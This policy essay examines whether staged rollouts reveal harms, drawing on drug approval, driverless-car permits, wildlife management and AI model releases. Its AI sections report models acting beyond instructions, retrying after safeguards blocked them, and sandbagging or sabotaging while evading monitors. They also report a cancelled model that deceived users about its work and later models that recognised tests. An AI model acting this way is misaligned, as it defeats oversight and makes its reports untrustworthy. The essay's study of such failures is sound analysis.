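A company needs new approval for seven kinds of change, including entering a new area, using a new type of road, adding a new vehicle model and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For cars, most of these changes also require 25,000 more test miles. Software updates are not among the seven, although new software could alter a car's driving more than a new body would. A company can apparently replace the software version that earned its permit without repeating the test miles, as long as it makes none of the seven changes.

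The rules may not last in their present form. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have them repealed days before Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026 (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reports that the suit concerns the permits for heavy trucks.

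### When a stage is worth the delay

| | Measured before the next stage | Who decides | Stop rule | Can exposure be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Reactions at each dose, then results against a comparison group | The company between phases, unless a regulator or ethics committee objects; the regulator before sale | Limits written into the trial plan, plus judgement | Supply can stop, but a dose already given often can't be undone |
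| Modified crops | Survival, gene transfer and effects on other species | National authority for field trials; EU procedure for sale | Duty to act on new evidence, with no general threshold | Usually, unless the genes have reached wild plants |
| Gene drives | Spread in cages; behaviour of strains without a drive | As for other modified organisms | The same duty, with little left to stop after release | Probably not, if the drive sustains itself |
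| Driverless vehicles | Miles, system failures, crashes and stuck vehicles | DMV | "Imminent hazard" or "unreasonable risk", judged case by case | Yes, though injuries remain |

A stage is worth the delay when it tests something the previous one couldn't. The farm-scale trials did this by adding farmers, and California does it by removing the driver. Repeating the same stage is a poor substitute. Suppose a pilot in a tenth of schools has an 80% chance of detecting harm. A clean result then lowers the probability that the tutor is harmful from 30% to about 8%. If two periods remain and schools can still withdraw the tutor, deploying it everywhere is now worth 1.43, while running the same pilot again before expanding is worth only 0.83. Even the lower figure assumes that the second pilot has an independent chance of detecting a harm the first missed, which it won't have if the exam doesn't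 measure that harm.

The length of a stage should depend on how long the harm takes to appear. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need only 50 days to complete the 50,000 miles California requires. If they started in June, they would finish before the winter rain, although the rules require the miles to cover the conditions in which the company plans to operate. A fixed waiting period of one year would be too short for a harm that takes two years to appear and much longer than necessary for one that appears in an hour.

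More exposure also yields little information without something to compare it with, as the Vioxx case shows. Drug trials have the strongest design for this because they assign patients to treatments at random. California asks companies to count crashes and failures but doesn't require a matched group of human drivers, so the DMV has to decide for itself how many are too many.

Stop rules involve a harder choice, between fixed thresholds and judgement. A fixed threshold is difficult to explain away afterwards, which matters when a company has spent years on the product. But nobody can set a threshold for an unforeseen harm, and a cytokine storm should stop a trial even if the plan doesn't mention it. Drug trials therefore use both. A doctor can stop a trial at any sign of danger, but shouldn't raise the dose past the plan's limit because the results look promising. California gives its regulator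 for self-driving cars wide discretion to stop a company, and almost as much to let it continue.

A slow rollout can be useful even when its stages produce no evidence, if the evidence comes from elsewhere. A country that adopts a drug late can learn from side effects that doctors have already found abroad, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, slower adoption limits the damage because warnings arrive with time. The delay exposes fewer people while others gather the evidence. But a deployer can't justify such a rollout by what it will learn from its own users, and if every country waits for another to go first, no one will produce the evidence.

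## What staged releases of AI models have revealed

AI companies mostly decide for themselves who gets a new model first, what to measure and when to give more people access. If deployment reveals what testing misses, these staged releases should have exposed failures that earlier tests could not have found. Some did, but the clearest example comes from use inside a company, and several of the best-known lessons could have been learned more easily.

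### GPT-2 and a flattering update

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in a plausible style. OpenAI published only the smallest of the four versions at first, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. OpenAI could not take back any of these releases, since it had published the weights.

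OpenAI also privately gave unreleased versions to university researchers, and much of what it learned came from them, including two findings that did not require a public release. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible they found the generated text. The full model scored 6.9 out of 10, barely more than the 6.7 of the next largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

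OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse during the public stages of the release. This was weak reassurance, because OpenAI had no logs or count of uses from which to calculate an upper bound on the rate of harm, and propagandists had little reason to use the weaker versions. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which left OpenAI with less to gain from withholding its version. The staged release helped people adapt more than it helped them learn about misuse, since it gave researchers nine months to study machine-written text and build tools to detect it.

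OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o exposed far more people to a failure that was much easier to find. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

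OpenAI had tried the update on a small group first. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, and the company released the update.

Existing tests could have detected the problem, because researchers had published ways of measuring flattery by 2023. Detecting it also did not require hundreds of millions of users. If the model flattered people in one conversation out of twenty, reviewers who read 60 randomly chosen conversations would have had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The small trial failed because it measured whether users approved of the model, and people often approve of flattery. A larger trial with the same measure would have made developers more confident in the same wrong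 conclusion.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for flattery, said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when its metrics looked good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It could learn quickly and undo the update because the model ran on its own servers. But much of what it learned was that it should have given more weight to evidence it already had.

### A model that kept trying

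OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

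In one case, the model published its results to a public software project after OpenAI told it to report them only internally. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a safeguard blocked its first attempt. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome no one would have approved.

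OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which it had done poorly. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it until the user has checked it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment." The case does support part of that policy. Staff found a kind of failure by using the model for real work that existing tests had not exposed, and OpenAI could stop because few people were using the model and someone was watching. Learning by deploying looks best under these conditions.

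The case gives much weaker support for public release. OpenAI found the problem without needing members of the public to use the model, and the trial did nothing to help society adapt. If anything, the case supports keeping a model inside the company until staff have used it for as long as customers will, and on tasks as hard.

Testing and use are also hard to separate in OpenAI's leading example. The model published its results to the outside project during an evaluation, not during an employee's ordinary work. It needed about an hour to get past the restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up. A long enough test therefore revealed the behaviour, and OpenAI now wants its tests to last as long as real tasks. Real use was valuable here largely because it showed the company which tests to write.

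An internal stage is also less contained than it sounds. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission to the public project, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries credited it. One came from a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic that another company was testing on the same problem. The leaked idea was a harmless improvement to a training method, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either. After the far more serious Hugging Face incident that month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

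It is harder to judge whether the repairs worked. OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, though one miss was a command that would have stopped every program the model was able to stop on its machine if the command hadn't timed out. Because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to failures like these, the replay provides little evidence of how well they catch new kinds of failure.

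The company also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access, but it didn't say how many sessions that covered. Long tasks keep the number of sessions small. If 50 copies of a model each work on one task a day, they produce 1,500 sessions in a month. Even if none goes wrong, by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as one in 500, which is too high for a company that gives the model to a million customers.

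Internal use also reveals some harms more reliably than others. Suppose ministry staff try the AI tutor among themselves, so that no pupil is exposed. If they have an 80% chance of detecting harm, the trial is worth 0.41, slightly more than the 0.36 for a closely monitored pilot in a tenth of schools. But adults who already know the material may not notice that the tutor would keep pupils from learning. If the chance of detection falls to 50%, the trial is worth only 0.09. Similarly, OpenAI's engineers were well placed to notice a model that ignored its instructions, but would be much less well placed to notice one that encouraged a lonely teenager's delusions.

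### Using old conversations to test new models

A company can test a new model on records of how people used the old one, and so learn from real use without exposing anyone to the new model. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that OpenAI published in June. Before release, the company has a new model respond to past conversations, with measures to protect privacy. For models that act on a computer, it simulates the results of their actions so that nothing happens on a live system. OpenAI says that this improved its estimates of how often models would misbehave after launch, revealed one unwanted behaviour before release, and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

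This is probably the best evidence for the idea that each deployment can make the next one safer. The method should catch problems like the 2025 flattery failure, since ordinary conversations were enough to provoke it. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

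The method assumes that people will ask a new model for roughly what they asked the old one. That holds for an incremental update but not for a model that can do a new kind of work. Until somebody had let a model work for days on end, there were no records of such work to replay. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes the related argument that ways of anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly because what an advanced system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software surrounds it.

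A new ability therefore still needs a first use. The replay method gives developers a reason to keep that use small and record it well, because they can test every later model on a few thousand good records.

### Who gets a dangerous model first

In 2026 the largest developers also began to limit their most capable models to approved customers. In a trusted-access programme, a company checks who its customers are and how they plan to use the model, then gives them abilities it withholds from everyone else. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all adopted this arrangement for the versions of their models that are best at cybersecurity.

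The main purpose of these programmes is to prevent misuse, although they look like the early stages of a drug trial. Companies therefore pick the customers least likely to attack anyone, and these customers teach them little about how others will misuse the model. Such a release can be a good way to learn only about things other than misuse.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The organisations were to find and repair flaws before other companies produced similar models. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

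The restricted release did not reveal the danger. Anthropic had already found thousands of serious flaws with the model in its own work, and it restricted access because of what it had found. But the release did teach it something about the rest of the software industry. Anthropic, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), reported 45 days later that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had meanwhile used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain:

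| Step | Flaws rated high or critical by the model or its reviewers |
|---|---|
| The model's own count | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | About 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Finding flaws had become much easier than repairing them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The count of repairs was probably too low, since the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun and some maintainers make repairs without announcing them. Still, a laboratory test could have measured the model's skill without showing how quickly volunteer maintainers would run out of time, which is the kind of social effect that Gans expects only real use to reveal.

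In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new member organisations and said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws towards repairing them. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It thus chose members by how badly they needed protection. This makes sense for defence, but it wouldn't produce a representative sample of how people use the model.

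Anthropic said much less about failures of the model itself. The update does include some figures on the model's accuracy: about 9% of the serious flaws that reviewers checked weren't real, and reviewers confirmed only 62% as high or critical. But it doesn't report whether the model ever exceeded its instructions while partners were using it, or whether anyone at a partner tried to misuse it. Anthropic had a sound reason to withhold details of its partners' findings, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to a count of the model's own mistakes.

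Anthropic planned to learn about misuse by trying new safeguards on a less dangerous model that more people could use. This separates the two purposes well, because vetted partners get the dangerous abilities while ordinary users of the weaker model test the filters. But attackers have less reason to work hard at breaking into a weaker model, so safeguards that hold there may fail on a stronger one. In June Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. By October it had expanded its programme for security professionals into three tiers of access, which included a newer Mythos model.

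### What GPT-6 Astra's stages could teach

In June 2026, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to only a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). OpenAI said it would continue testing during the preview as it worked towards wider availability, so delaying the wider release could produce evidence even if the partners' own use didn't.

The public stages of GPT-6 Astra's release were too close together for much of that. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. At this level a model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The release began two days later. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI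 would first limit the model to businesses. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) described the first group as a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days".

When the stages of a release are only days apart, a developer can notice that a service keeps crashing or that a filter blocks half of all legitimate work, but probably not that someone has committed fraud or that an agent has been quietly changing a company's records. The order of the release makes more sense as protection than as a way to gather information. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only a small group of testers would initially get the model's advanced cyber abilities, with more defenders to follow. Most customers would use a version that refuses such work, so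 OpenAI would learn more from them about the safeguards and refusals than about the abilities that made it cautious.

The more informative stages came before release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required new versions of Astra to pass behavioural tests before staff could use them, then restricted them for a period before making them widely available inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this internal use shaped the safeguards for customers, including a monitor that looks for unauthorised behaviour and can stop it. The card's account of internal deployment mentions the monitor but not the failures that led to it, so outsiders cannot judge how much staff use contributed.

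OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very difficult security tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The incident had given OpenAI a way to measure a serious fault in a model that customers already had. However, public deployment did not lead to this discovery, since the incident itself arose in a test.

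Astra's perfect score also calls for caution. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It added that readers should weigh this absence alongside signs that the model can tell when it is being tested. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may even be a warning sign. OpenAI revised the card several more times in September, but none of the changes it listed reports a failure that customers had found.

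Some of the most worrying findings about Astra could hardly have come from customers. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The testers knew what the model was doing because they had asked it to. In ordinary use, when a monitor misses an act of sabotage, the logs contain no record of the miss. Testing may therefore reveal more than deployment about harms that a model can hide, however many people use the model.

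### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, cites reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell users about things it had or hadn't done. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model fell short of what the company wanted in staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

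Here testing before release supplied the decisive evidence, and the public was never exposed to the model. The failure was of the same general kind that staff had seen in the long-running model, so it is hard to argue that only real use can reveal such behaviour. However, OpenAI had spent the summer turning earlier failures into tests of whether models stay within their authority. If it used those tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, the earlier internal use helped lead to the cancellation, and the case supports learning from deployment as well as testing before it.

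Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has to find a line between a model that stays within scope and one that gives up lazily when a task gets difficult. Because of this trade-off, real use is more informative than a simple test of obedience. A model that stops at every obstacle would pass such a test, but it would annoy customers, and the company would be under pressure to make it more persistent again. A useful test has to measure both obedience and persistence, on tasks hard enough for the two to conflict.

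The decision applied to only one model in the series. OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then, after a brief pause, it had resumed training its most capable systems with their internet access cut off.

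GPT-6.2 Astra had not clearly solved the problem that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It may still have been far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said only that the cancelled model was worse than it wanted, so outsiders can't compare the two or tell where OpenAI set the limit for release. OpenAI did tighten access, reserving the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests for a smaller group that it approved separately.

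GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz suspects that it held back on some of them, because that best fits the mixed results. If models increasingly recognise tests, good results before release become less reassuring, and evidence from real use becomes more valuable. But OpenAI relies partly on monitoring its models' reasoning to learn from real use, and it found that in some tests the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring. If a monitor's chance of catching a failure falls from 90% to 45%, the company needs twice as many sessions without an alarm to rule out the same rate of harm. If the monitor mainly misses failures that the model has reason to hide, no number of sessions will be enough.

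## Whether findings change later decisions

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra fairly easily because no customer depended on it yet. Once a product is in use, someone has to be willing and able to change it. In Gans's model, the planner withdraws a harmful tutor as soon as she can, but real officials sometimes continue a policy for years after learning that it is failing.

Two fields have long enough records to show how often findings change later decisions. Managers of rivers, fisheries and wildlife have tried to run policies as experiments since the 1970s, and American regulators have let companies sell some drugs on early evidence since 1992. The record for AI is much shorter, but it now includes one case that went from deployment to a ban.

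### Policies as experiments

Adaptive management treats each decision about an uncertain system as an experiment and revises it based on the results. The ecologist C. S. Holling developed it as an alternative to the usual environmental assessment, in which experts predict a project's effects once, before it is built. Holling, Bazykin and colleagues wrote *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) for policy makers dissatisfied with the traditional procedures. Carl Walters, who co-wrote that book, worked out the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Holling and Sundstrom's *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (2015) describes the ideal as a policy that partly delivers products and partly tests the causes of uncertainty, so a fishery managed this way would still have to produce a catch.

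The method has four steps:

1. State rival models of how the system works.
2. Choose an action for which the models predict different results.
3. Monitor what happens.
4. Shift confidence towards the models that predicted best, and decide again.

People most easily neglect the second step. Suppose that in one model of the AI tutor, pupils learn more because they practise more, and in another, they learn less because the tutor does their thinking. Both models predict better homework, so a ministry could collect homework marks for ten years without finding out which is right. The models predict different results on an exam that pupils sit without the tutor. To test them further, the ministry could give half the schools a version that refuses to supply answers, which should remove the harm if the second model is right.

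A passive manager does what looks best today and updates the models from whatever follows, while an active manager will sometimes choose what looks worse today because the result will be more informative. *Adaptive management*, an archived overview, describes the active form as including learning in the objective. Gans's planner is active when she accepts an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period to find out whether the tutor is safe. A passive planner with the same beliefs would keep the tutor out of schools and, if only use produces evidence, never learn whether it is safe.

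### Duck seasons

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to set duck-hunting seasons since 1995. Its *Adaptive Harvest Management* lists four requirements for this: a few possible sets of rules, several population models, a weight for each model and a mathematical statement of the objective.

The original models for mallards in the middle of the continent differed on whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mostly kills birds that would have died anyway, and on whether crowding reduces breeding a lot or only a little. Combining the answers gives four models, which each started with a weight of 25%. The hunting rules range from a closed season to a "liberal" one, which in the Mississippi valley allows 60 days of hunting and six ducks a day. The restrictive option there allows 30 days and three ducks a day.

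Every spring, crews count the ducks from the air, and Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the models whose predictions were closest to the count. Suppose two equally weighted models predicted 7 million and 8 million mallards, with a typical error of 0.7 million, and the crews estimate 7.2 million. The first model's weight rises from 50% to 65%. If the models had predicted 7.2 million and 7.4 million, the same count would have raised that weight to only 51%.

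The most useful part of the arrangement is a precalculated table that sets the hunting season for each combination of duck numbers, habitat and model weights. Officials can still argue about the objective or the models, but they don't have to decide each year how to respond to a low count.

By the late 2010s, more than 90% of the weight had moved to the models in which crowding matters little. The dispute about hunting was much less settled, partly because the service doesn't vary the season to learn from the results. It has chosen the liberal option every year since the late 1990s, and thirty similar seasons provide little evidence about the effects of a different one.

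HuntingLife (2026) reports that mallards fell 11% in 2026 to 5.9 million, 26% below the long-term average. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl season outlook* nevertheless forecasts another liberal season in 2027–2028, because the models still show the harvest to be sustainable and water on the prairies affects duck numbers more than hunting does. A low enough count would still shorten the season. Findings have also changed the daily limit for pintails, another duck, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service raised from one to three in 2025 after scientists rebuilt the model for that species.

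### Floods from Glen Canyon Dam

Since 1963, Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona has trapped most of the sand that used to rebuild beaches downstream in the Grand Canyon. In March 1996 the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, released 45,000 cubic feet of water per second for seven days to test whether an artificial flood would lift sand from the riverbed onto the banks.

The flood built up sandbars within the first few days, but surveys showed that much of the sand had come from other sandbars rather than the riverbed. Managers had assumed that sand from the tributaries accumulated on the bed for years, but the river carried most of it away within months. A flood at the wrong time could therefore erode the sandbars it was supposed to restore.

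The bureau timed its next experiments, in November 2004 and March 2008, to follow fresh deliveries of sand, and ran each for 60 hours instead of seven days. In 2012 it adopted a protocol that allows a flood of up to 96 hours in spring or autumn when enough new sand has arrived. Five floods followed between 2012 and 2018.

The experiments clearly changed how the bureau operated the dam, although the rule came sixteen years after the first flood. The trigger also leaves the final decision to officials, who have to weigh findings about sand against other uses of the water. In autumn 2021 there was enough sand for a flood, but the bureau didn't release one because the reservoir was very low. Each flood also reduces electricity generation because it sends water past the turbines.

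### How rarely projects complete the cycle

Work on ducks and dams is among the best-known successes of adaptive management. In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 attempts to plan adaptive management of rivers and coasts in which he had taken part. Only seven had led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. Most of the rest had disappeared without a visible result or had not moved beyond modelling. He blamed the cost and risk of experiments, people protecting their own interests, conflicts over values, and modellers who kept improving their models instead of testing them.

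In 2013, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer reviewed the literature on adaptive management and found 1,336 articles, only 61 of which were presented as accounts of carrying it out. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data.

Both figures are imperfect measures of how often the method fails. Walters judged projects he knew personally, and a park manager may change a policy without writing a journal article. But Walters had more reason than most to want the method to succeed, and Westgate and colleagues used a criterion that is easy to meet, since a project can publish monitoring data without changing a decision.

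The legal scholar Holly Doremus argued in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (2011) that agencies adopt adaptive management without first asking whether they can learn anything useful, and that it lets them put off difficult choices. J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman examined court cases in *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010) and found that agencies often practised a diluted version, closer to improvisation than to planned learning. An agency can approve a project and promise to adapt later without ever specifying which findings would lead it to do so.

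Wording mattered in a 2007 case about the delta smelt, a small Californian fish. Federal wildlife officials had approved plans to keep pumping water out of the fish's habitat. If measurable warning signs appeared, the plan required only that a group of experts meet. The experts might recommend protective steps, but managers could decline them. A federal judge rejected the approval because nothing made it reasonably certain that anyone would act.

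### Selling a drug before the proof

In the United States, accelerated approval lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be how often tumours shrink instead of how long patients live. The company then has a legal duty to run a confirmatory trial, usually a large comparison like those in phase 3, to show that the benefit is real.

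The FDA created accelerated approval in response to the HIV crisis, when patients were dying while trials continued. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. So the drugs' immediate benefits can justify many of these approvals, regardless of what doctors learn from using the drugs.

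Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* traces the 344 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted between June 1992 and December 2024:

| Outcome | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Trial confirmed the benefit, and the FDA gave full approval | 189 |
| Withdrawn | 45 |
| Still unresolved | 110 |

About one in five of the 234 approvals that had reached an outcome ended in withdrawal. The FDA had granted 87 of the 110 unresolved approvals within the previous five years, so most of those weren't obviously delayed. The products covered by the other 23 had been on the market for more than five years without a final answer.

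Trials often run late. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with incomplete trials had missed their original completion dates. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was almost five years late. One of the 24 concerned a lung cancer drug for which 34,000 to 36,000 Americans might be eligible. The two counts use different methods, so comparing them can't show how much punctuality improved.

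Approving a drug can delay the evidence about it. Once patients can get the drug from their own doctor, fewer of them will join a trial in which they might receive something else. Wider use therefore doesn't always bring faster learning, because in this case it makes the best evidence harder to collect.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. In its later guidance, the agency looks for a realistic completion date, signs of progress and patients already enrolling. Companies must now report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. A new council of senior officials oversees the programme and met three times in 2025, according to the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*.

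Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The reform can't be the only cause, because the FDA had begun reviewing old approvals before Congress acted. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Part of that fall may be an artefact, since a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have been on the market for nine years before being withdrawn.

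The lung cancer drug Zepzelca is a fairly smooth case of findings changing a later decision. The FDA approved it in June 2020 for patients whose cancer had grown during or after earlier chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. The confirmatory trial enrolled 724 people. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy. Serious treatment-related side effects were less common with Zepzelca, at 35% against 64%, but the drug had not extended life as hoped. Its maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the results on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September.

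The decision came less than four months after the announcement, but by then patients had been taking the drug for six years. Regulators who want an earlier answer will gain more from starting the trial sooner than from speeding up the withdrawal.

### Taking permission away

Jazz agreed to the withdrawal, as most companies do. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026) reports that manufacturers requested 92% of withdrawals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found only three cases in which a company contested a withdrawal the FDA proposed.

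The same delays would matter a great deal for the AI tutor. Suppose each period in the example lasts five years, and the planner deploys the tutor everywhere, finds harm at the end of the first period and then needs some months to remove it from schools. Each month of delay lowers expected value by 0.018.

| Contested drug | Months from the FDA's proposal to withdrawal | Value of the tutor plan with the same delay |
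|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | +0.13 |
| Pepaxto (multiple myeloma) | 7 | 0.00 |
| Avastin (breast cancer) | 11 | −0.07 |
| Makena (preterm birth) | 30 | −0.41 |

Pepaxto is the only one of the three that the FDA withdrew under its new powers. It was also the easiest to withdraw, because the manufacturer had already stopped selling it in the United States in 2021. Nobody yet knows how quickly the new procedure would work against a company defending a profitable drug.

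Sometimes the regulator hesitates. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack a protein called dystrophin. Important FDA staff thought the drug was unlikely to help unless it restored dystrophin to at least 10% of normal levels. In the trials, it reached less than 1%. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirming a benefit and still sells the drug.

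Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, Elevidys, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the FDA gave it full approval anyway. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency abruptly demanded that Sarepta stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA relented for patients who could still walk. The campaign shows why withdrawing permission is much harder than refusing it. Once a product is in use, some people believe they depend on it, and they are much easier to identify than anyone who would have benefited from a refusal.

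The faster procedure doesn't apply to ordinary approvals. In October 2021, the FDA gave ordinary approval to Tavneos, a drug for a rare blood vessel disease. In April 2026, it proposed to withdraw the drug over fatal liver injuries and doubts about the data from its main trial. The manufacturer, Amgen, disputed the FDA's case in a 104-page reply and can still ask for a public hearing and go to court, according to UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US* (2026).

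*Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on cancer drugs that lost one approved use but stayed on sale for another. Doctors used the drugs less after a confirmatory trial went badly. So findings can change decisions without an order from a regulator, if the people choosing the product hear about them and have an alternative.

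### From undressing apps to a European ban

AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into sexual images of real people have spread since 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In 2019 the maker of the DeepNude app withdrew it days after journalists wrote about it, but others soon offered the same service. In 2020 the security firm Sensity found that users of one Telegram bot had shared altered pictures of more than 100,000 women. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, required companies to disclose deepfakes but did not ban tools for making sexual ones.

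The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025, again without a ban. Weeks later, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing sexualised versions of photographs for users of the social network X, who posted them there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

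On 15 January 2026, a group of 57 members of the European Parliament asked for a ban, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that the Commission confirmed in March that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images. Parliament and the national governments agreed on a ban on 7 May and signed the final law on 8 July. The ban began to apply on 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal and more than seven years after DeepNude.

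The deployments did prompt the rule. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers cite the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems as a reason for changing the list of banned practices. The timing supports this explanation, since the Commission proposed no ban before the scandal and Parliament afterwards refused to accept a law without one.

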